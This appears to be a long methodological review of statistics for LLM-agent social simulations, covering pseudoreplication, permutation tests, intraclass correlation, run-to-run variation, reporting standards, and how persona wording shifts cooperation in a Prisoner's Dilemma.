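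Identical agents can lack independence even when they never interact. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls it pseudoreplication to treat single responses from a model as if each came from a different participant. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), many of the responses came from the same prompts, so counting rows as independent would have inflated one sample size more than a hundredfold.

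Hurlbert recommends reducing each treated unit to one number, usually its mean, and analysing those numbers. Extra measurements within a unit make its mean more precise but do not add to the number of units. In his setting, more complex models that keep every measurement add no power and are easier to get wrong. Billot and colleagues also recommend analysing cluster averages when there are very few clusters, because the usual individual-level models tend to give too many false positives with fewer than about 30 clusters.

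### An exact test on thirteen runs

Following this advice leaves 13 numbers per scenario for the main comparison. In Greenfield, the run averages were:

- **With talk:** 2.06, 1.88, 1.50, 1.56, 1.81, 1.63, 1.63, 1.38
- **Without talk:** 0.63, 1.19, 0.63, 1.00, 0.38

Thirteen runs are too few to check whether the averages follow a bell curve, which many standard tests assume. A permutation test avoids that assumption by counting splits, as with the eight lake totals. If talk made no difference, any five of the thirteen runs were equally likely to be labelled "without talk", and there are C(13,5) = 1,287 ways to choose them. The two-sided p-value is the share of these labellings with a difference in means at least as large, in either direction, as the observed one. The real labelling is always among them, so the p-value cannot be zero. Phipson and Smyth wrote *Permutation P-values Should Never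 Be Zero* (2010) because so much genetics software reported zeros.

In Greenfield, every run with talk had more drift than every run without it, so no other labelling gives as large a gap in that direction. The largest gap in the opposite direction comes from labelling the five highest runs "without talk". Their mean is 1.80, against 1.03 for the other eight, and this gap of 0.77 is smaller than the observed 0.917. The real labelling is therefore the only one of the 1,287 with a gap of at least 0.917 in either direction, so p = 1/1,287, or 0.0008.

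In Riverton, one run with talk and one without both averaged 0.9375, so the actual labelling and the one that swaps them give the same gap. Three labellings in the opposite direction also reach a gap of 0.912, because the runs with talk were more spread out there. That makes five labellings in total, so p = 5/1,287, or 0.0039.

When both groups have the same number of runs, swapping their labels leaves the size of the gap between them unchanged. The real labelling and its swap therefore both count towards p, so the smallest possible p with n runs per condition is 2/C(2n,n).

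| Runs in the two conditions | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 0.0008 |

A study with three runs per condition cannot reach p < 0.05 on this test, however large the effect. Zheng and colleagues had this problem when they replaced the extracted memories with plain excerpts of conversation. They compared three runs with briefs and talk against three with neither, and the gap in Greenfield was 1.708, nearly twice their main result. The p-value is 5.9 × 10<sup>−8</sup> if each of the 24 agents on each side counts as an observation, but 0.10 if each run does. They call this evidence exploratory.

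Some of their other results still use the number of agents as the sample size. After talking, agents predicted the budget choices of their own group better than those of the other group, with p = 1.8 × 10<sup>−8</sup> in Greenfield. That p-value is calculated as if the 64 agents from eight runs were independent. The agents had also heard from their own group for 30 rounds and had no information about the other.

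The permutation test checks for any change in the distribution of drift between runs with and without talk, so a difference in spread can affect the p-value even if the averages are equal. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) offers an adjusted version that performs well in this case with as few as four treated clusters and a similar number of controls. In Riverton, the variance among runs was about four times as large with talk as without. But the gap between conditions there is still nearly five standard errors after estimating each condition's variance separately, so I don't expect the adjustment to overturn the result.

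The test also assumes that the runs were interchangeable apart from the talk. A change in server settings between sets of runs would break that assumption. Nobody can now check whether the settings changed, because the logs of the earlier runs do not fully record the numerical precision, the batching or the code version.

### Writing alone

The main comparison shows that 30 rounds of talk raised drift, but not that contact with others caused the increase. An agent that talks also produces a lot of text, spends longer on the budget and builds up memories, and any of these might change its later answers.

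The solo-writing condition tests this. Each agent has the same brief and the same kind of memory, but no partner. In every round it reasons privately about the budget, reconsiders from another angle, and then states its current view. The prompts forbid it to address, quote or imagine another person. That makes 3 calls per agent per round, or 720 per run, plus 240 for memory, which matches the number of calls in the runs with talk. Zheng and colleagues fixed this design in July 2026, before they looked at any of its results. (Comparisons at equal computation matter even more when the outcome is how well a team performs a task.)

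Compared with the brief alone, solo writing raised drift by 0.69 in Greenfield (p = 0.016) and 0.71 in Riverton (p = 0.008), about three quarters of the effect of talk. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was 0.230 in Greenfield (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in Riverton (p = 0.392).

These results undercut the claim that social contact causes the drift, because most of the effect appears without any contact and chance could account for the rest. Adding talk does raise drift, but the mechanism may be little more than a long history of generated text. The first part of the study's title, *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence*, emphasizes the part of the effect with the weakest support.

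The results also don't rule out an effect of contact. The 95% intervals for the remaining difference run from −0.03 to 0.48 in Greenfield and from −0.10 to 0.51 in Riverton, so contact could account for half of the total effect. Averaging the two scenarios gives a difference of 0.215 with a standard error of about 0.11, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Based on the spread among the existing runs, detecting differences of this size 80% of the time would take about 17 runs per condition in Greenfield and about 50 in Riverton.

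The two conditions also differ in ways other than contact. They are matched on the number of calls but not on the amount of text, because the earlier runs did not save token counts. Being told to reconsider from another angle may unsettle an agent either more or less than ordinary conversation does. The solo runs came later and used a different server configuration, with the model on one processor instead of two. Hurlbert warns against separating treatments in time like this.

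Earlier work gives some reason to suspect that the accumulated text causes drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reviews evidence that models drift from their assigned personality during long exchanges, including a Llama model that drifted within eight rounds of talking to itself. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of drift in long coding sessions, compares each session with filler text of the same length and structure. A similar condition here would show how much drift comes from length alone.

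Another useful condition would give agents the messages from a recorded run, so that they read a partner's words but nobody responds to theirs. Comparing this condition with solo writing would show the effect of reading someone else's words, and comparing it with live conversation would show the effect of getting replies. Both comparisons need equal amounts of text, and all the conditions should run in random order on the same server.

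### How alike the agents in a run are

Drift alone doesn't show that the agents stopped being independent, because eight agents could each drift by 1.7 without influencing one another. Agents are dependent when those in the same run resemble each other more than they resemble agents from other runs. The usual measure of this is the intraclass correlation.

Let σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> be the variance between runs and σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> the variance among agents within a run. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that lies between runs:

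ρ = σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>)

As *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation* explains, the average of m agents in one run has variance σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>/m. More agents shrink the second term but leave the first untouched. Writing σ<sup>2</sup> for the total variance and substituting ρ turns this into

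(σ<sup>2</sup>/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the variance that m independent agents would give. The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which dependence inflates that variance. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.129, the highest correlation in the study, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.129, or about 1.9. Forty agents in five runs then carry as much information as 21 independent agents, and a standard error that ignores the runs is too small by a factor of about 1.4.

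| Scenario and condition | Intraclass correlation | Agents | Equivalent independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenfield, brief and talk | −0.079 | 64 | 64 |
| Greenfield, brief only | 0.129 | 40 | 21 |
| Riverton, brief and talk | 0.034 | 64 | 52 |
| Riverton, brief only | 0.043 | 40 | 31 |

The correlation of 0.129 comes from runs in which the agents did not talk, so talking cannot have produced it. In runs where they did talk, the estimates were close to zero or negative. On this measure, the study provides no evidence that talking made the agents in a run more alike.

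An estimate of the intracluster correlation is negative when run averages differ less than expected from the scatter among agents. This usually happens by chance when the true value is near zero, according to *Intracluster correlation coefficients for sample size calculations related to cardiovascular disease prevention*, but competition can make the true value negative. In the fishing village, for example, one agent's large catch leaves less for the others. Zheng and colleagues treat negative values as zero when they compute the design effect.

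All four estimates are very uncertain, which is a common problem with few clusters, as Billot and colleagues also point out. If the true correlation were zero, an estimate from five runs of eight agents would typically be off by about 0.09. Reducing this error to 0.03 would take about 40 runs. The estimates may also miss some dependence, because agents talked only within their group of four. Any resemblance created by talking would affect 12 of the 28 pairs of agents in a run, and the other 16 would dilute it.

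The best evidence of dependence is what the agents wrote about the budget. Every five rounds, the researchers asked the agents for their beliefs and measured how many words their answers shared. In Greenfield, the gap between overlap within groups and overlap between groups rose from 0.059 at round 5 to 0.087 at round 30 when agents had briefs and talked, and from 0.027 to 0.109 when they talked without briefs. The gap stayed flat when they wrote alone. Part of this is shared vocabulary, and the researchers chose the measure afterwards, but it does show that agents in contact became more alike on the subject they discussed.

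A low correlation between agents in the same run does not justify counting them as independent. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that concern about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence and hypothesis testing. He has a point in that sharing a run does not by itself make two agents' outcomes correlated, and if the correlation were zero, the design effect would be 1. But a handful of runs is too few to establish that the correlation is zero. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the need to allow for clusters depends on how researchers sample and assign treatments, and not on the correlation alone. Here the researchers assigned talk to whole runs. Analysing the runs leaves the estimated effect unchanged, and the lost statistical power matters little when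 the effect is this clear.

The same formula shows that adding agents to each run has limited benefit. As m grows, the information from k runs approaches that from k/ρ independent agents. With ρ = 0.129, five runs can never provide more information than 39 independent agents, even with a million agents in each run. *How to design efficient cluster randomised trials* (2017) makes the equivalent point about adding patients while the number of hospitals stays fixed.

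### Other outcomes and other models

Zheng and colleagues did not preregister the study externally, and they named the personality questionnaire as their primary outcome in the paper itself. They had two other off-topic or partly off-topic measures, one of conformity to a majority and one of consistent wording. Talk changed neither measure in Greenfield, but it made agents less conformist and more consistent in Riverton. If conformity had been the primary outcome, the paper would have reported an effect in one scenario out of two. Multiplying the main result's p-values by three, to allow for three possible outcomes, still gives 0.002 and 0.012, so the result withstands some of this flexibility. That correction does not cover other choices, such as how to score the questionnaire.

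Evidence from other models is mixed. The first five had only three runs per condition and scenario. All five showed more drift with talk when averaged over the scenarios, which would happen by chance one time in 32. Leaving out the confounded DeepSeek-V3 comparison raises that chance to one in 16. The researchers later ran five models with the full eight runs against five:

| Model | Effect of talk, Greenfield | p | Effect of talk, Riverton | p |
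|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.645 | 0.0008 | 1.289 | 0.0008 |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 0.631 | 0.0008 | 0.836 | 0.0008 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.533 | 0.11 | 1.125 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.112 | 0.11 | 0.003 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.108 | 0.81 | 0.295 | 0.48 |

Talk clearly affects some models but hardly affects GPT-4.1-mini. The GLM-4.7-Flash results can't show whether talk matters, because the model's answers were close to random. When it was asked the same questions twice with an identical prompt, its answers drifted by 4.85, compared with 5.67 for random ratings. The provider can change which model runs under the name used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The solo-writing condition used only the original Qwen model, so we don't know whether the partner or the text made the difference for the others.

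It is also unclear what a personality questionnaire measures in a language model. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, gave 11 models a questionnaire on the same five traits, followed by tasks that measured risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a behaviour, 3 were significant, and only 1 of those was in the expected direction. Asking the model what it intended to do in the specific task predicted behaviour much better. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that direct questions and short scenarios aimed at the same traits ranked the models in unrelated orders.

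Zheng and colleagues accept much of this and describe drift as a change in responses, not in personality. On that reading, the questionnaire is just a fixed set of off-topic questions, and doubts about its validity do not undermine the finding that answers changed, though they do limit what we can conclude from it. A shift of 0.18 points per trait gives little reason to expect the agents to act differently. Adding a short behavioural task before and after the conversation, such as the card game Kocielnik and colleagues used to measure risk-taking, would directly test whether they do.

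## Variation between runs in a simulated forum and an opinion network

Zheng and colleagues needed only eight runs against five to show that talk raised drift, because the effect was large. Most researchers don't know the size of the effect in advance and have to decide how to use a limited number of runs. Thirty runs of one configuration measure its behaviour precisely, while three runs in each of many settings measure each one less precisely but can show whether a result survives a change of model or topic. A simulated forum and a network of debating agents are examples of the two choices.

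### Thirty runs of one forum

*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of the technology section of Voat, a defunct site similar to Reddit. Each run starts with 50 agents and lasts 30 simulated days. Agents join and leave daily, share links from a fixed catalogue and comment on one another's posts. They all use Dolphin Mistral 24B, an uncensored model that will write rude comments, and have no individual memory between actions. The researchers ran the forum 30 times with the same settings and different seeds, then compared it with 30 separate 30-day windows from the real site.

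| Measure | Simulation, mean (99% interval) | Spread between runs | Voat, mean (99% interval) | Spread between windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root posts | 593 (577–610) | 5% | 569 (495–642) | 26% |
| Comments | 904 (880–927) | 5% | 733 (601–865) | 36% |
| Unique users | 610 (595–625) | 5% | 591 (505–677) | 29% |
| Daily active users | 37.3 (36.6–38.0) | 4% | 32.7 (27.7–37.6) | 30% |
| Mean toxicity | 0.143 (0.135–0.151) | 11% | 0.119 (0.108–0.129) | 17% |
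| Users in the core | 19.6% (18.6–20.7) | 10% | 5.1% (4.2–6.1) | 38% |

Spread here is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic. The core is the densely linked centre of the largest connected group of users.

The amount of activity hardly changed from run to run, but toxicity and the shape of the network varied more. Clustering, which measures how often two of a user's contacts also interact with each other, had a spread of about 29%. The run-to-run variation of below 12% that Tomašević and colleagues report covers only a selection of their measures.

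The 99% intervals come from the usual formula for a mean, x̄ ± 2.756 × s/√30, where s is the standard deviation across runs. They are estimates of the average over many runs, and single runs vary much more widely. The interval for comments is 880 to 927, but if the runs follow a bell curve, the 99% range for a single new run is about 774 to 1,034.

Overlapping intervals are also weak evidence that the simulation matches Voat. The 99% interval for the difference in root posts runs from about 50 fewer in the simulation to 100 more. For daily active users, the intervals for the simulation and Voat overlap, yet a test of the difference gives p = 0.016. Tomašević and colleagues therefore treat overlap as a sign of coarse agreement only. Some of the agreement is also by design, because they set the growth and posting rates using other windows from the same forum.

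The amount of activity varied between four and seven times as much across real windows as across simulated ones. Every run had the same settings, whereas Voat's users and news changed from month to month. The standard error of the difference in comments is 49 with 30 runs and would have been 52 with five, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Voat. The other 25 runs therefore added almost no precision to that comparison, and five full-length runs of each of five variants would have been more informative. The extra runs helped more with toxicity, where the standard error is 0.005 and would have been 0.008 with five runs.

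The modest gap in mean toxicity combines two errors in opposite directions. Simulated root posts were almost four times as toxic as real ones (0.116 against 0.031), while simulated comments were less toxic than real ones (0.161 against 0.189). More runs would not have revealed these errors without separate means for root posts and comments.

### The shorter sensitivity runs

Tomašević and colleagues also tried ten variants, changing one setting at a time, in runs of 10 days instead of 30. Neutral personas cut mean toxicity by 47% and left the number of comments almost unchanged. Giving agents a more equal share of the activity raised daily posts by 80%, a far larger change than any new seed produced in the main runs.

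The 10-day baseline barely resembles the main simulation. It had 4.7 daily active users, compared with 37.3, and a mean toxicity of 0.459, compared with 0.143. Activity grows during a run, so a shorter run should be less active, but an eightfold gap suggests that something else differed too. With neutral personas, the 10-day forum's toxicity was still about 0.245, well above the main simulation's. The result is therefore good evidence that personas can affect toxicity in this software, but only weak evidence that neutral personas would halve it in the 30-day forum.

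The paper does not give the number of runs per variant, which its bootstrap intervals depend on. The software produces these intervals by repeatedly drawing runs at random from the existing ones, with replacement, and averaging each draw. With only three runs, a 99% bootstrap interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest. If runs are equally likely to fall above or below the true mean, all three would fall on the same side of it, and the interval would miss it, 25% of the time. Clustering in one variant rose by 301% without counting as a clear change, which gives an idea of how noisy the small networks were. The largest shifts are probably real, but "no clear change" in this panel could hide a substantial effect.

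### Three seeds in many settings

*Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) spreads its runs much more widely. Twenty-five agents discuss a contested question, such as abortion or immigration, for ten rounds. A separate model rates the stance in each agent's text from −1 to +1, and the variance of the 25 stances measures how much the group disagrees.

The researchers combined three models, four topics and three seeds into 36 cells. They ran each cell once with every agent alone, seeing only its own previous text, and once on each of three networks, for a total of 36 solo runs and 108 group runs. In the first network, every agent reads every other agent. In the second, a "small world", each agent has about six neighbours, mostly nearby on a ring. The third has two loosely connected communities.

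Average variance fell from 0.573 to 0.075 in the fully connected groups, but it also fell to 0.324 among the solo agents, so half of the apparent effect of discussion occurred without any discussion. The loss beyond solo (the solo run's final variance minus the group's) averaged 0.212 over all 108 group runs and was positive in 98 of them.

Subtracting one run's result from the other's within a cell makes the estimated effect more precise, as using common random numbers can, because differences that affect both runs cancel out. The two runs share a model, a topic, a population and the text of the first round, which the software generates once and reuses. When the two conditions have equal variances and their paired results have a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated effect by 1 − r. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, as doubling the number of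 runs would.

The gain is probably limited here. In 21 group runs, every agent ended with the same stance. The final variance in those runs was therefore zero whatever the population, and the loss beyond solo equalled the solo run's variance.

Pairing also creates dependence. Each solo run is used in three comparisons, so one odd solo run shifts all three. Fadel and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole cells, which gives a 95% interval of 0.166 to 0.260. They still expect the interval to be somewhat too narrow, because cells with the same seed share their starting opinions and networks across models and topics, so the study's 36 cells contain only three populations.

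Fadel and colleagues print the result of every group run, so readers can check how much variation between runs matters. The average loss beyond solo is 0.24 for seed 7, 0.18 for seed 42 and 0.22 for seed 123. Treating these three averages as the observations gives an interval of 0.14 to 0.28, about one and a half times as wide as the published one. The seeds agree well, and the extra width comes from having only three of them. The effect of reading other agents is secure for these models and topics, though the design doesn't show which aspect of reading them causes it.

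The loss beyond solo had the same sign for all three seeds in 28 of the 36 combinations of model, topic and network. We would expect 9 if positive and negative signs were equally likely, but 27 if each run independently had a 91% chance of being positive, which is the overall rate (98 of 108 runs). The count of 28 therefore adds little evidence beyond the overall rate.

Agreement among three results is even weaker evidence about any one combination, since three coin flips all match a quarter of the time. Results that agree can also differ in size. For Llama agents discussing abortion in the fully connected network, the three results were 0.35, 0.34 and 0.04.

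Using a single baseline run per cell and network also made another comparison in the study misleading. Fadel and colleagues tested three strategies for preserving disagreement, and most groups that used them kept more of it. But in the ten cases where the baseline group had kept at least as much disagreement as the solo agents, the strategies seemed to do harm in 35 of 40 comparisons. Those ten baselines were unusually diverse, partly by luck, so almost any second run would have looked worse. For the other seeds of the same combinations, the strategies helped about half the time. The researchers recognised the apparent harm as regression to the mean and did not conclude that the strategies cause harm.

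### New groups in every run

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran each of four conditions ten times in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*. In each run, twenty-five agents, divided into two arbitrary groups, live in a virtual town for three days. The software repeatedly tells each agent whether it feels threatened by the other group. The threat can be realistic (to safety and resources) or symbolic (to values and traditions), and the four conditions are no threat, realistic threat only, symbolic threat only, and both.

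Every run used a new seed and a new division of the agents into groups. With one fixed division, a result might depend on who was in which group, for example if two quarrelsome neighbours were on opposite sides. Averaging over forty divisions reduces this dependence. Every run used the same 25 personas and the same town, so the results might still depend on those.

New divisions also add noise to the comparison between conditions. The researchers could have kept the benefit of new divisions and avoided this noise by drawing ten divisions and using each in all four conditions, which would have paired the runs as Fadel and colleagues did.

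Crossing the two threats uses the 40 runs efficiently, because the estimate of each threat's average effect uses all of them, comparing 20 runs with the other 20. The interaction is how much one threat's effect depends on the other. When measured as a difference between two differences, it has twice the standard error of an average effect, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many runs.

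Realistic threat raised the rate of hostile actions more than symbolic threat did (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). The interaction was −0.15, so symbolic threat added almost nothing once realistic threat was present. The model used 37,105 hourly records and included separate baselines for agents and runs, which addresses much of the dependence within a run. A second analysis of whole towns gave nearly identical coefficients, but its 2,050 hourly rows still came from 40 runs.

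The two levels of analysis gave different results in a further set of 160 runs that also varied where the groups lived. Segregating the groups had no clear effect in the agent-level model (p = 0.15) but a large one in the town-level model (p < 0.001). Reducing each run to its total rate of hostile actions would help show which result to believe. It would also avoid controlling for the previous hour's hostility, as both models do, even though the threats may have caused that hostility.

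### When runs split into distinct outcomes

An average is a poor summary when runs end in different ways. Llama agents discussing elections in the small-world network had losses beyond solo of 0.54, −0.24 and 0.56. In two runs the group lost far more disagreement than the solo agents, and in the third it kept more. The mean, 0.29, is not close to any of the three results. Mistral agents discussing immigration in the same network had results of −0.34, 0.18 and 0.11, but their mean of −0.02 looks like no effect.

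Averaging the stances themselves would be worse. All 21 groups that reached complete agreement did so at one end of the scale or the other. If half the runs in a condition end at +1 and half at −1, the average is a neutral stance that no group held. Fadel and colleagues therefore sort final states into classes and count the runs in each. All three seeds ended in the same class in only 8 of the 36 combinations.

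Three runs can easily miss a split in outcomes. If 70% of runs end one way and 30% the other, three runs will all end the same way 37% of the time (0.7<sup>3</sup> + 0.3<sup>3</sup>), and ten runs will do so about 3% of the time.

Some outcomes don't fall into separate classes but are so skewed that one run dominates the mean. *MANGO Arena* (2026) describes a simulated supply chain in which small swings in customer demand can grow into much larger swings in factory orders. The researchers repeated their games with the same prompts, seeds and settings, and in one game the measure of this growth went from 6.9 to 113.4. The seed fixed customer demand but not the model's sampling. In the first round of games, a fire in the supply chain barely changed the factory's average for a model named Luna (63.6 without the fire and 59.5 with it). In the second round, the fire multiplied the average by about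 six. Each round had three seeds, and taken alone, the two rounds would have supported confident but very different conclusions about the fire's effect.

### What to publish about the runs

The result of every run is the most useful thing to publish. A grid of 108 numbers takes up half a page, and both the recalculation by seed above and the examples of split outcomes came from it. If there are too many runs to print, a plot with one dot per run gives nearly the same information.

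Studies should report the spread between runs alongside any interval for the mean. The interval narrows as runs are added, but the spread does not, and a reader planning a new study needs the spread to work out how many runs to do. With very few runs, an interval may overstate how precise the estimate is. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that solve planning problems, has three repeats and reports their standard deviations only as description. However, one of the three was chosen because it best matched the main results, and choosing a repeat this way tends to make the spread look smaller than it is.

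Researchers should also count failed runs by condition and say what they did with them. Suppose villages with a message board sometimes crash because a long quarrel overflows the model's context window. Dropping the crashed runs removes quarrelsome villages from one condition only, so the board will seem to make villages more peaceful. Failed calls within a run matter for the same reason. Some baseline games in the first round of *MANGO Arena* had failed calls, and an early draft attributed Luna's odd results to them. That explanation was incomplete, because Luna's games with the fire had no failed calls and still varied enormously.

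Finally, readers need to know the stopping rule, which is how the researchers decided when to stop adding runs. If there is no effect, but researchers test for one after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 runs and stop as soon as p falls below 0.05, they will find one about 14% of the time. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand or by using a test designed for repeated testing. Runs added later can still be legitimate if the paper identifies them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), which simulates a labour market, has a table of run counts for each experiment that separates the original runs from those added in response to reviewers.

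### Recording the model and its settings

When a second team repeats a simulation and gets a different result, it needs to know whether it ran the same simulation. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, reviewed 28 published simulations to see whether the papers gave enough detail to rebuild them. They extended ODD, the standard template for describing agent-based models, with items specific to language models. Each item scored 0 if someone rebuilding the simulation would have to guess, 1 if the paper partly specified it and 2 if the paper fully specified it.

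| What the paper should specify | Mean score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| The agent's architecture | 1.63 |
| Personas | 1.57 |
| How the prompt is put together | 1.14 |
| Model version and inference settings | 0.48 |
| How the software turns replies into actions | 0.37 |

Inference settings include the exact model version, the provider and date of access, the temperature and the numerical precision. No paper recorded a system fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply to identify the build of the model and serving software that produced it. Thirty-seven percent of papers scored 0 on the number of runs, and 93% did not report how often the software failed to read a reply, although every simulation needed a rule for whether the agent would then try again, lose its turn or act at random.

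These gaps block replication because a different result could have too many explanations. The second team's result might differ by chance, because the team chose another temperature, or because it received another model under the same name, as users of deepseek-chat did through ten releases. Published variation between runs helps readers assess only the role of chance. Without the settings and the build, nobody can tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new study tested something else.

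Amazon Bedrock doesn't provide a fingerprint, so Downes and colleagues, who ran their own test simulation there, recorded the dated model name and the period of access instead. Models with openly published weights are easier to identify. Abdurahman and colleagues, for example, could name the exact compressed copy of Mistral that they ran.

Even full records rarely allow a word-for-word repeat of a run. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) lists the processors, drivers and software versions, but notes that identical output would still require sending prompts one at a time. The realistic aim is for a second set of runs to produce a similar distribution of results, which is another reason to publish the first set in full.

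The review's scores are approximate because one person did all the coding with a new scheme, but the finding that fingerprints are missing does not depend on fine judgements. Nobody has yet shown that papers following the template are easier to replicate.

### Simulation output as draws from a posterior

*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, proposes a more ambitious form of reporting that treats simulation output as draws from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over an unknown quantity after taking the evidence into account. The posterior is written p(θ | E, c), where θ describes the agent population, such as its mix of strategies, E is the environment and c is the prompt configuration.

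Researchers would then report a summary of the whole distribution, its sensitivity to prior assumptions, a calibration check, and whether different values of θ produce distinguishable output. For the calibration check, they choose a known θ, simulate data from it, estimate θ from the data, and see where the true value ranks among the estimated draws. Over many repetitions, every rank should be equally common.

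The main benefit would be to separate precision from accuracy. In a toy population of 25 agents with a known mix of strategies, the distance between the simulated and true mixes fell from 0.21 after one round to 0.008 after 100, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the temperature raised from 1 to 3, the distance settled just as firmly, but at 0.057. The forum has the same problem. Thirty runs put its toxicity between 0.135 and 0.151, and further runs would narrow that range around a value higher than Voat's 0.119. The fourth item also matters for the forum, since personas, prompts or the choice of links could each explain the overly toxic root posts.

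A simulation may not produce a posterior at all, because a posterior combines a prior with observed data, and a forum run has no written prior and no observed data. Its results are more naturally described as the outcomes to expect from one configuration. The calibration check also needs a known true value, which is available for a toy population but not for a population of language models. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, warns that repeated sampling from a language model can look like Bayesian inference without coming from a coherent probability model, and that accurate predictions do not imply well-calibrated uncertainty. Researchers can report the full distribution and its sensitivity to the prompt without calling it a posterior, and for the forum they can check accuracy directly against Voat.

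## A Prisoner's Dilemma with reworded personas

All thirty runs of the simulated forum used the same prompts, so they could not show whether different wording would have changed the results. Ye and colleagues used a much simpler simulation, a game between two agents. They rewrote the agents' persona in another format, intending to keep its content the same, and cooperation changed by 76 points.

### The game and the three personas

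In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but both score more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Here the two agents in each pair had the same model and persona, played ten rounds, and could see the history so far. The researchers ran each condition 30 times, treated the run as the unit of analysis, and measured how often the agents cooperated.

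The persona is a strategic player who wants to maximise its long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit and adjusts its strategy to gain an advantage. One version is two sentences of prose, another is a bulleted list of four instructions, and the third puts the same four instructions in a table with the labels "Goal", "Observation focus", "Strategy" and "Style".

In the May paper, the gap in cooperation between the prose and bulleted personas was 76 points for GPT-5.2 and 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) followed up with exact figures in October, in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose persona and 23.0% with the bulleted one, a gap of 75.2 points (95% interval 62.0 to 88.3).

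| Change in format | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose to bullets | −75.2 | −77.7 | −35.7 | −1.3 |
| Prose to table | −1.2 (not significant) | −14.3 | −36.0 | −7.7 |
| Bullets to table | +74.0 | +63.3 | −0.3 (not significant) | −6.3 (not significant) |

The figures are changes in cooperation, in percentage points.

The prose mentions "staying competitive" at the end of a sentence, whereas the bullets make "stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction. That extra emphasis could plausibly make an agent defect more. But the table contains the same instruction, word for word, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 97% of the time when given the table, so the layout or the labels must matter a good deal. Perhaps an agent treats being competitive as less important when it appears under "Style".

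Each format appears in only one text, so the study can't separate the effect of bullets in general from the effect of this particular list. The evidence supports the claim that replacing this prose with this list greatly reduces GPT-5.2's cooperation in this game. Supporting a claim about bulleted personas in general would take perhaps twenty different personas, each written in all three formats.

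Unreadable replies could also have contributed to the gap. If the software could not read a reply after one retry, it recorded a defection, so a format that produced more malformed replies would appear less cooperative. This is easy to check because the logs record whether each reply was readable.

### Playing against fixed opponents

The effect of a format also depends on the opponent. The researchers had single agents play against four simple programs, including one that always cooperates. Against that program, an agent earns 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round with the table than with the prose, the largest possible gap, so it must have cooperated in essentially every round with the prose and defected in essentially every round with the table. Yet when two agents played each other, the same two personas produced cooperation rates of 98%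 and 97%. Testing only pairs of agents would have suggested that the prose and the table were interchangeable.

DeepSeek also appeared stable in only one setting. Switching from prose to bullets changed its cooperation by 1.3 percentage points when two agents played each other, but by about 10 points on average against the fixed programs.

Ye and colleagues attribute these differences to interaction between agents, which can amplify or dampen the effect of a format. For GPT-5.2, switching from prose to bullets had an effect of 27 points against the programs and 75 points between two agents. Amplification is plausible in a repeated game, because one early defection can provoke others. However, the prompts changed along with the opponent. Prompts for paired agents described the opponent as "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing", while prompts for agents facing a program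 said that the opponent followed a fixed policy. An agent that believes it is playing a copy of itself may cooperate because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Giving both groups the same description of the opponent would separate the effect of interaction from the effect of that belief.

### Changing the game's description and the agents' memory

Two further tests kept the prose persona and changed other parts of the prompt. In one, the researchers described the game in standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk. When two agents played each other, moral language raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19.3 percentage points compared with the standard description, while no other model's cooperation changed by more than 9 points between any two descriptions. Against the fixed programs, switching from moral to risk language changed Claude Haiku 4.5's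 cooperation by an average of 11 points.

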